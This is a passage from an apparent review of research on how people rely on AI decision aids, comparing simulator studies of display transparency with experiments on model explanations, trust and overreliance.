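The narrower definition can reverse the impression a study gives. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people judged such things as skin lesions and fake videos. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Assuming people never abandoned an answer the AI shared, they ended up agreeing with it in about three-quarters of all cases,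 which looks like heavy reliance. But they adopted its answer in only about 29% of disagreements. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people were poor at recognising good advice and reluctant to take it.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found three competing approaches. Ten studies used the traditional approach, which counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten looked only at cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. They calculated how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance). The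 other two studies examined whether the technology dominated the person, for better or worse.

When someone is initially wrong, receives correct advice and follows it, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional approach but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance approach. One paper could therefore report high overreliance and another low overreliance from the same decisions.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also leave out the harm an aid can do by confirming a mistake, because they only count cases where the person and the aid disagree. Suppose the coastguard officer wrongly thinks a ship is a trawler, and the aid wrongly agrees, so the officer stops checking and lets the ship pass.

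Researchers can calculate these measures only if people give their own answer before seeing the aid's, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. The convoy operators saw RoboLeader's suggestion straight away, so researchers can't tell from their results which suggestions changed anyone's mind. Answering first also prompts people to think, which is one of the remedies for unread explanations. People may therefore rely on the same aid differently at work, where its recommendation is often already on the screen.

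All of these measures are based on hindsight. A researcher would record four cases of overreliance for the officer who follows the aid only in clear weather, although the officer could not have known that the aid was wrong in those cases. Some recorded overreliance therefore results from a sensible policy, and a fair benchmark is the best performance possible with the information on the display.

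Raees and Papangelis add that most of the measures assume that a task has a single right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects the AI's advice. A doctor who receives a page of advice from a language model might keep most of it, correct one dose and delete a paragraph. Researchers can score each statement separately, as in the tests of error-spotting, but then they must decide whether a wrong dose should count as much as a wrong date.

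## Simulator experiments with operators

In a simulator, researchers decide in advance which recommendations are wrong and record who accepts them, so they can test whether a more transparent display improves decisions as well as ratings. The US Army researchers who devised the SAT levels did much of the early work. Jessie Chen, SAT's lead author, co-authored all five studies that Bhaskara reviewed in 2017.

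### Early results in favour of transparency

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner recommended a best plan and a backup. Every participant used three displays of increasing transparency for eight missions each. The planner's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, so always accepting it would have been right in 15 of the 24. The planner made these mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

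Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency. Neither self-reported nor objectively measured workload increased, and people took no longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved people's performance but increased their response times and workload. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, for example, people saw how accurate and how uncertain an automatic target classifier was. They classified more targets correctly and trusted the classifier more, but they took longer to decide and their workload increased.

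The planner in Mercado's experiment was equally unreliable with all three displays, so the rise in trust did not reflect better advice. Trust may have become better calibrated if people had underrated the planner at first, but a rise alone doesn't show that.

The same problem affects some early studies of a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, found that people who received more information about the robot reported higher trust in it, and concluded that the display was effective for calibrating trust. That conclusion needs evidence that people had trusted the robot too little before. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic*, also studied a robot and reported that transparency helped calibrate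 trust without excess workload but did not support situation awareness.

A later experiment with the squad robot had more encouraging results for understanding. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the developers of SAT, describes it in detail. The robot chose its own actions, so it was not strictly a decision aid, but its display used the same kinds of information. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a screen of icons. They used four versions of the screen:

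- The simplest showed the robot's state, its goal and what it had detected around it.
- Another added the main motive for its current action, such as saving time.
- A fuller one added predictions, such as when it would arrive and what resources it would have used.
- The fullest added uncertainty, drawn as a halo around symbols on the map.

Participants answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot. They understood its reasoning better when the screen showed predictions as well as the robot's motive than when it left the predictions out. The effect was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. This result is slightly surprising, since the motive was the part meant to explain the robot's reasoning. Perhaps a motive such as "saving time" means more to people who can also see that the robot will be late.

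Participants also became better at anticipating what the robot would do. This may be partly because the display showed the robot's own forecast, so they could read the answer off the screen. Trust was highest with the predictions, and workload did not differ between the versions. Adding uncertainty did not help further.

### Mixed results for uncertainty

The group then tested displays for IMPACT, a program that recommends plans for using several kinds of unmanned vehicle to defend a base. An early evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), combined a focus group with usability tests and an experiment. When the display showed uncertainty, people seemed to find it less usable, but they performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface.

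Bhaskara compared these studies and found that their results conflicted on the effects of showing uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display showed uncertainty, and usability ratings rose when it showed reasons and uncertainty. With the squad robot, showing uncertainty did not raise trust, and with IMPACT it lowered usability ratings.

This conflict is hard to resolve because the experiments added information to the display cumulatively, usually with uncertainty last. If people did worse once it was added, they might have misunderstood it or had too much to look at. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the recommendation and its uncertainty without the reasons.

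### The convoy experiments

The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues challenged the idea that more information is better. The researchers had predicted that giving operators a reason for a recommendation would help them, but that further detail would overload them. In the first experiment, operators wrongly accepted fewer recommendations when they were given a reason, but the number rose again when they were given further detail. However, operators differed widely, which the group averages don't show.

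Each group had 20 operators. In the group given no reason for the suggestions, two operators rejected all six wrong suggestions and six accepted all six. In the group given a reason, nine rejected them all and nobody accepted them all. In the group given both a reason and the age of the report, six rejected them all and two accepted them all. The six who rejected them all also accepted all the good suggestions, so they made no mistakes in 18 decisions. Only six other operators in the experiment made no mistakes. Some operators could therefore use the reason and the age together without error, while others shown both did little better than operators given no reason.

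In the second experiment, another 60 people could see hazards on the alternative route as well as on the current one. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer and described how much weight it had given to each hazard. Operators accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, but they also rejected more good ones. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the group averages. A higher d′ means operators were better at telling good advice from bad, and a higher c means they were more reluctant to accept advice.

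| Experiment and display | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Good advice rejected, out of 12 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| First, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| First, with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Second, recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Second, with reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
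| Second, with reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The clearest comparison is between the two groups that saw only a recommendation, because they differed only in the map they were shown. Seeing more hazards made operators much more willing to reject advice, but hardly any better at choosing which advice to reject. Their average score fell from 14.1 right decisions out of 18 to 13.2. Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, the dissertation on the same experiments, reports that operators who saw more hazards rejected more advice whether or not RoboLeader explained its recommendations. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from an ambiguous explanation. The added information did reduce misuse, but much of that misuse was replaced by disuse.

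The extra rejections in the second experiment may have occurred because operators could see hazard symbols on the route RoboLeader recommended, and some rejected good detours that looked dangerous too. In the first experiment, the instructions said that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, and nothing on the map contradicted this.

In the second experiment, the reasons RoboLeader gave for its suggestions made little difference. Operators who saw no reasons already accepted only one in six wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. There was more room with good suggestions, since these operators rejected nearly a third of them, but giving reasons did not help.

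The results for workload resemble Mercado's. Operators who saw reasons did not report significantly more work in either experiment, and in the second their pupils were smaller on average than those of operators who saw only recommendations, which suggests less mental effort. But once an operator had acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read RoboLeader's explanation while the convoy stood still and no new threats appeared. The experiment shows that reading reasons can take little effort when everything else is paused, which is rarely the case in a moving vehicle.

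### Licensed crews and time pressure

The convoy operators were volunteers recruited through a university, who trained for the task for about an hour and a half. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear control-room simulator, and their results further complicated the early case for transparency. Licensed crews already know what a plant should be doing, so they can judge an automated action in ways a newcomer cannot. They also have established habits for reading their displays, which a new display may disrupt.

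A later series of experiments at the University of Western Australia examined how people accept or reject advice from an automated system. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose vehicles for a task, and transparency made their use of the system's advice more accurate. Information about how confident the system was did not bring the same improvement.

The Australian researchers also tested whether transparency protects people from time pressure. A transparent display did not stop accuracy from falling when people had to hurry, though it could still make them more accurate than a plain recommendation would. Designers therefore can't rely on a fuller display to make up for time pressure.

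In 2025, the group reported that extra information helped only when it came with a recommendation. This suggests that people used the information to check the recommendation, because information that helped them solve the problem themselves should have been useful without one. Checking is usually easier than solving, because an operator who knows which vehicle the system prefers can look for a reason to reject that vehicle without comparing all the others.

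### Army aviators and the transparent panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reached the most negative conclusion about transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026), they recommend that aircraft hide the workings of their automation by default in demanding conditions. Their evidence comes from 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

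The aviators sat at a desktop simulator and did four jobs at once. They put out warning lights by pressing buttons, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and moved fuel between tanks. The automation could take over any of these jobs, and did most of them about as well as a novice, with a target score of 80%. A model of the task estimated the aviator's workload. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system proposed or began to take over a job. When it fell below a lower limit, the system proposed or began to hand one back.

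Vogl and colleagues varied whether handoffs were voluntary or forced and whether the display was transparent or opaque. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it, while in forced handoffs the system made the change itself. The transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. The opaque display had only the switches. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with all four combinations, in an order that varied between people.

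The researchers expected the transparent panel to lower workload and raise situation awareness and trust. According to their summary, it raised workload (p = .002), the opaque display produced better comprehension and projection (p = .005), and transparency alone did not raise trust (p = .098). They found the best overall results with opaque displays and voluntary handoffs.

The detailed results support only part of this. The p-values for workload and awareness come from tests that each combined ten measures. Such a test can show that two displays produced different results overall, but the individual measures are needed to tell which display was better and in what respect. The table gives the averages for the most informative measures. Vogl and colleagues report the multitasking and warning-light scores as negative numbers, so that a higher value means more workload, but the table omits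 the minus signs.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
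| Trust in the system's performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Felt understanding of the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.16 | 5.10 | 4.96 | 5.05 |

The aviators did not report more work with the transparent panel. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between the displays. Both are better with the transparent panel in the table, but the summary describes them as worse. Either the table or the summary must have the direction wrong, and the printed results don't show which. The claim that transparency raised workload is therefore much less certain than its p-value suggests.

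The summary is half right about awareness. Comprehension was higher with the opaque display, but projection was far higher with the transparent one (0.54 to 0.72, against 0.21 to 0.36). Vogl and colleagues say in their discussion that opacity improved projection, but in their conclusion that transparency supported it. If the table is correct, the panel helped aviators anticipate what would happen next but made them worse at keeping track of what had just happened.

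The display, which showed the workload estimate and the limits that governed the automation, did not significantly change the aviators' trust in the system's performance or their sense of understanding it.

The handoff method had a clearer effect on comprehension, which was higher with voluntary handoffs on both displays. One of the comprehension questions was which jobs the automation had done in the previous round. Someone who has just pressed the switch is likely to remember this, so the advantage may reflect memory for one's own actions more than a better understanding of the system.

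Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust (p = .002), but the questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly. They base this conclusion largely on the aviators spending less time watching the fuel task while the automation was running it, which they interpret as more trust. It could equally be too much trust, since automation that scores about 80% gives a careful pilot good reason to keep checking.

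The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The automation took over tasks, and its suggestions concerned only who should do them. Nobody scored those suggestions as right or wrong, so the study could not measure overreliance on mistaken advice. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust some of the system's settings, so any drawback could have come from the extra information or the extra controls.

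Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that 24 people is a small sample, that trust may take longer than a morning of testing to develop, and that a desktop program lacks the motion and danger of flight. They compared only two amounts of transparency, so they could not determine whether a smaller panel, or one that appeared on request, would have worked better. Their advice to show such information on demand is sensible, but they didn't test it.

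### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many respects that no single factor can explain their results, but reasons seem most useful when the operator has information that the aid lacks. Mercado's planner lacked the commander's intent, and RoboLeader did not take account of the commander's latest messages. Displaying the aid's reasons lets the operator see what they leave out. The developers of SAT describe a similar case in their review. A system bases its plan on three constraints, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. Without the reasons, the operator might never realise that a better plan exists.

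This would also explain why RoboLeader's reasons lost their value in the second convoy experiment. The map already showed the hazards on both roads, so the explanation mostly repeated what operators could see. It also showed how RoboLeader had weighed the hazards, but it was less likely to give operators a new fact to check against the commander's messages.

The type of information also affects whether the operator can tell what to do with it. An operator can compare "Potential roadside bomb" directly with a message saying that the road is clear. With the age of a report or a halo around a symbol, the operator must also judge how much less to believe the advice. Some people judge this well, like the six convoy operators who used the report's age without making a mistake. Showing uncertainty may have improved performance with IMPACT because that display made the judgement easier, but the studies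 did not compare different ways of showing uncertainty on the same task.

Time and task load are also plausible causes. Convoy operators read their explanations while the simulation was paused, whereas the aviators had to glance at the panel while a circle drifted and fuel drained away. If the panel did interfere, it may have been because looking at it meant looking away from something else. Researchers could test this by running the convoy task with and without the pause. If reasons helped only with the pause, that would be good evidence that time to read them made the difference.

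The effect of training is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it. Convoy operators had to score at least 90% on tests of the map symbols and their tasks before they could begin. The aviators had to reach 60% on each of the four jobs, then had four short practice runs with the automation. They were experienced pilots but new to this system. A panel that distracts someone in the first hour might become easy to read after a month, as most cockpit instruments do.

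People also differ in how well they handle the same display. In the first convoy experiment, people who were good at rotating shapes in their heads gained an advantage when RoboLeader gave its reasons, but lost it when the display also showed the report's age. In the second, operators with lower working-memory scores accepted more wrong suggestions. Averages from a small group therefore depend partly on who took part.

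### What simulators can and cannot show

Simulators are the best source of evidence on whether a display changes decisions, because the researchers know the right answer, every operator sees the aid make the same mistakes, and nobody is hurt when an operator follows bad advice. In the first convoy experiment, the researchers assigned people to displays at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to arise because one group was more suspicious to begin with.

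To observe enough mistakes, however, researchers have to use aids that make a lot of them. RoboLeader was wrong in a third of its suggestions and Mercado's planner in three-eighths. If RoboLeader had been wrong only 1% of the time, an operator who got 18 suggestions in 90 minutes would see a mistake about once every eight hours, and researchers would need 50 hours with each person to observe six.

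An operator who keeps meeting mistakes has a good reason to read the explanations, but one who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may no longer look at them. A display that cuts wrong acceptances by two-thirds in a 90-minute experiment could therefore have much less effect on an aid that rarely fails, even if the operator would understand the explanation if they read it. The experiments also can't show how long the benefit lasts, since people used each display for a few hours at most.

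The participants' motives differ from those of people at work. Convoy operators received $15 an hour or course credit, and the researchers dismissed three people from the first experiment and two from the second for falling asleep. A soldier whose own vehicle was approaching the bomb would presumably pay more attention, but might also be under much more stress. It is unclear which difference would matter more.

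Small samples limit what researchers can conclude when they find no effect. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 people would give them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. In a study of this size, workload may rise somewhat without the increase being statistically significant. The same caution applies to the second convoy experiment, where reasons had no significant effect on wrong acceptances, and to the aviators' trust ratings.

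Few of these experiments tested whether operators understood the aid itself. The squad robot study asked about the robot's reasoning, but the convoy experiments did not test understanding of the aid, and the aviators were mostly asked about the state of the four jobs. Operators may have made better decisions because they understood the aid, or because the display drew their attention to a message they would otherwise have missed. Both effects are useful, but only operators who understand the aid are likely to recognise a kind of mistake they have never seen it make.

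## Experiments with explanations of model predictions

Experiments with statistical models test people's understanding of the aid more often than simulator experiments do. Participants usually sit at their own computers and judge one case at a time, such as an apartment or a loan application, with the model's prediction beside it. Some also see how the model works or why it made that prediction. They have no other task to attend to, and researchers can recruit hundreds of them online.

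If a model is simple, the display can show the whole formula. Otherwise it usually shows a chart. A SHAP chart uses bars, dots or arrows to show the Shapley value of each fact about a case, which is how much that fact raised or lowered the prediction. LIME lists similar contributions, which it estimates by fitting a simple model to cases close to the one in question. A saliency map colours the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that influenced the output most.

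### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from the presentation. The two-fact formula was

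price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment of 750 square feet with one bedroom and one bathroom, this gives $840,000. The apartment had sold for $849,000. But the formula doesn't adjust for how many bathrooms a home of a given size needs. The researchers invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. The second and third bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that.

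In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The guess tested comprehension, and people who saw the two-fact formula did best on it. On ordinary apartments, however, this group followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw either formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave much the same results.

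This is surprising because anyone who reads the formula can see that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. The other groups may have benefited from a misunderstanding. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled the estimate down.

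In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. Seeing a formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The weight a person gave to the advice was how far they moved towards the model's figure, as a share of the original gap. For example, someone who moved from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.5 million would have a weight of 0.4. People gave about the same weight to the two-fact formula as to the hidden eight-fact model.

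The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the formula still corrected the model's predictions less for two apartments with odd layouts, so the misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula had overloaded people with information and made them overlook the layout.

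I'd be cautious about the word "overloaded", since the formula had only three numbers in it.

The price may have looked justified simply because the sum on the screen adds up correctly. A warning about the layout would counter that impression too.

### Comprehension and trust measured together

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 199 participants understood an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. It also measured how well participants thought they understood the algorithm and how much they trusted it. Some displays had a bar chart of how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision, while others showed only the attributes and the decision. Some displays let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others only let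 them browse a fixed set of applicants.

A quiz tested whether people knew which attributes drove the decisions and could predict the effect of changing them. Both the bar chart and the adjustable display raised quiz scores. The adjustable display took longer to use, but it also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. People who saw the bar chart learned more without feeling that they had, which is the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth.

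Trust did not depend on the display or on how well people understood the algorithm. This makes sense, because knowing how an algorithm weighs test scores doesn't reveal whether it picks good students. Learning the weights might also increase trust among people who think test scores matter and reduce it among people who think the scores are unfair, which could leave average trust unchanged.

In *How Much Information?*, a 2016 experiment, Kizilcec found that a little information can raise trust and more can lower it. An earlier example comes from a university course where some teaching assistants marked more strictly than others. According to The Living Library, an online digest of articles, the professor raised the marks of students with strict assistants and emailed the class a full explanation of the method, but more complaints followed, some angrier than before.

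Kizilcec's experiment used an online course in which students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the results. It had 103 participants, according to the marketing research service WARC. With medium transparency, students got a paragraph about how the grading worked. With high transparency, they also got the raw marks from their peers and the exact adjustments. Students whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they got only the paragraph. For students who got the grade they expected, transparency made no difference to trust.

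The raw marks may have given disappointed students something specific to dispute, such as a harsh mark from one peer. But the result doesn't show how much information is best for an operator. The students had no advice to accept or reject, and the experiment did not establish whether the system deserved more trust or less.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Many experiments had found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. The problem with these experiments, according to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020), is that the model was usually much better than the people. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. In such a task, as with the coastguard officer who distrusted a better aid, people become more accurate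 simply by following the model more often.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

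People helped by the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence. They scored 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

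An explanation can lead people to accept more of a model's right answers and also more of its wrong ones. These two effects can cancel out in the average score even if they are very different in size. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation leads people to accept an extra 2% of the right answers, it can also lead them to accept up to an extra 10.5% of the wrong ones without lowering their average score (0.84 × 2 = 0.16 × 10.5). With a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit would be 38%. An average score can therefore hide a large rise in overreliance, especially when the aid is usually right.

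Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the reviews, phrases chosen by a person improved accuracy no more than those chosen by software, although more people rated them as helpful (53% against 38% for beer reviews). For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Those results show how persuasive arguments affect people, but the arguments contained no information about how the model worked.

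The exception was book reviews, where explaining the model's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to be wary of the model. The experiment compared explanations with a display that already showed the model's confidence, so explanations might still help when confidence isn't shown.

The participants were crowd workers, and experts might be harder to mislead. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who had to decide whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps on the chest X-rays. For a biased model, these maps could highlight areas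 irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without any model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The difference of about 2 points that explanations made to the biased model's effect was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +7 points, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the explanations did not undo most of the harm. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have checked the explanations for signs of bias.

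### Adding text to explanation charts

A written commentary might help people who can't read the charts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts, including SHAP charts and a saliency map of a faulty circuit board. Each of the 128 participants saw every chart once with the text and once without. Half saw all the charts with text first, and the other half saw them without text first.

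After each chart, people rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the way the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The estimated increases in the statistical model were 0.35 and 0.26. Understanding rose for all seven charts, and most for the circuit board. Only 75 people passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar. An earlier group of 63 people who read explanations by GPT-4o also had similar results.

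The result is solid evidence that people feel they understand more, but doesn't show that they do. Participants didn't have to predict what a model would do, or explain what a colour on a chart meant. The researchers compared the texts with experts' explanations while developing their instructions to the language model, so the texts may well have been good. But a fluent but wrong description of the chart might have raised the ratings just as much, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

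A proper test would also need to include questions about what a chart leaves out, because Xuan, Small and colleagues found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people draw unsupported conclusions about information that explanations don't specify.

The time people spent on each page is another reason for doubt. The text for the circuit board is about 200 words long, which takes most people close to 50 seconds to read. Yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reading such a text in full and studying the chart as carefully as before would add only 5% if a page without text took around a quarter of an hour. People probably skimmed the text, or read it instead of examining the chart.

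Truss and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The text raised felt understanding by 0.351. People whose understanding rating rose by one more point tended to raise their trust rating by 0.682 more. Multiplying these gives 0.239, almost all of the 0.255 rise in trust, so the text seems to have increased trust by increasing felt understanding.

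However, the researchers controlled only who saw the text and when, not how well anyone understood the charts, so 0.682 is a correlation between two ratings that the same person gave on the same page. Suppose the professional tone of the text impresses half the participants, who raise their understanding rating by 0.7 and their trust rating by 0.5, while the other half change nothing. The average rises are then 0.35 and 0.25, close to those in the study. The analysis would multiply 0.35 by 0.5/0.7, get 0.25, and attribute the entire rise in trust to understanding, although understanding has no influence on trust in this example.

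The analysis would work equally well with trust as the cause of felt understanding. The text also gave people other reasons to trust the system. For the circuit board, it mentioned that saliency maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to value the system but doesn't help people understand it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish the mechanism and that the text may have created an illusion of understanding.

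Even if the text did increase trust through real understanding, this would not show that people's trust was better calibrated, because the participants had no advice to act on and the experiment did not vary whether the predictions were right.

### Comparing explanation types and tests

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that the explanation people say they understand best may not be the most useful. In the study, 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications. The explanations listed the important factors, showed similar applicants, stated a rule, or gave a counterfactual (the change that would have altered the prediction).

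People rated counterfactual explanations as less understandable, but the explanations improved their overall accuracy and led them to follow the model more when it was right. Lists of factors, the type of explanation most research has studied, did not improve accuracy. A counterfactual may be harder to read because it describes an applicant who doesn't exist, but it also shows how close the decision was. If an extra $200 of income would have changed a rejection to an approval, a loan officer has good reason to review the application again.

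The participants also ranked the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy as less important to their decisions than the explanations. Yet they relied on the model significantly more when its confidence was high, so their account of what influenced them was incomplete.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, split 60 people into three groups of 20 to learn about explanations of image classifiers. One group asked questions of a chatbot trained for the purpose, another used the ordinary version of the same chatbot, and people in the third read about the explanations on their own. Before and after, participants took a test of their understanding and rated it themselves. The trained chatbot produced the largest gains in test scores, self-rated understanding, trust in the explanations, and ability to use the explanations to choose the best classifier.

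Here the measures rose together, perhaps because people could ask about whatever confused them. But with only 20 people in each group, the size of the gains is uncertain, and trust in an explanation is not the same as trust in the classifier. The chatbot could also be wrong, since the program used to remove false statements from its training conversations was right only 79.5% of the time in tests.

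Information about how well a model performs may help people more than information about how it works. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000. The model was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%). The table shows how often people were right.

| Information on the display | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
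| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with advance notice that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did better on average than someone who always followed the model, and neither gained more than one case in 40. Both groups received information that changed from case to case, but it helped only when it was accurate. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half the model's mistakes came with high confidence. On those high-confidence mistakes, these two groups were more likely than the others to follow the wrong advice. Ratings of trust in the model and knowledge of how it worked did not differ between the groups.

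### Where the outcomes diverge

A dash in this table means that the study's main findings don't cover the outcome.

| Study and what it added | Tested comprehension | Felt understanding | Trust | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: a simple formula | Better | – | Slightly more confidence in one experiment, no change in its repeat | No change | Worse in three experiments, no change in one |
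| Cheng and colleagues: a chart of the workings | Better | No change | No change | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues: an adjustable display | Better | Higher | No change | – | – |
| Kizilcec: details of grading | – | – | Up with some detail, down with more, if the grade disappointed | – | – |
| Bansal and colleagues: reasons for the answer | – | – | – | Often better | Worse on two tasks, better on one |
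| Jabbour and colleagues: saliency maps | – | – | – | Slightly higher accuracy with a standard model | No significant change with a biased model |
| Truss and colleagues: text beside charts | – | Higher | Higher | – | – |
| Cau and Spano: counterfactuals | – | Lower | – | Better | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: a trained chatbot | Better | Higher | Higher, in the explanations | – | – |
| Behzad and colleagues: confidence or accuracy for similar cases | – | No change | No change | Better | Better if confidence was low, worse if it was high |

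Ratings of trust were a poor guide to what people did. In the first apartment experiment, people with the two-fact formula were more confident in the model's predictions but followed them no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model. In the income experiment, people changed which advice they followed but did not report more or less trust.

Understanding how a model works also takes different knowledge from catching its mistakes. A person can predict the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms from the formula alone, but to reject that price they must also notice the layout and know that buyers won't pay $700,000 for two spare bathrooms. This may be why explanations helped with book reviews, where most people could recognise the model's mistakes. But expertise isn't enough if the expert doesn't think to check. The clinicians knew which parts of an X-ray matter,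 and the saliency maps still gave them little protection from a biased model. The red message in the apartment experiment worked by showing people where to look.

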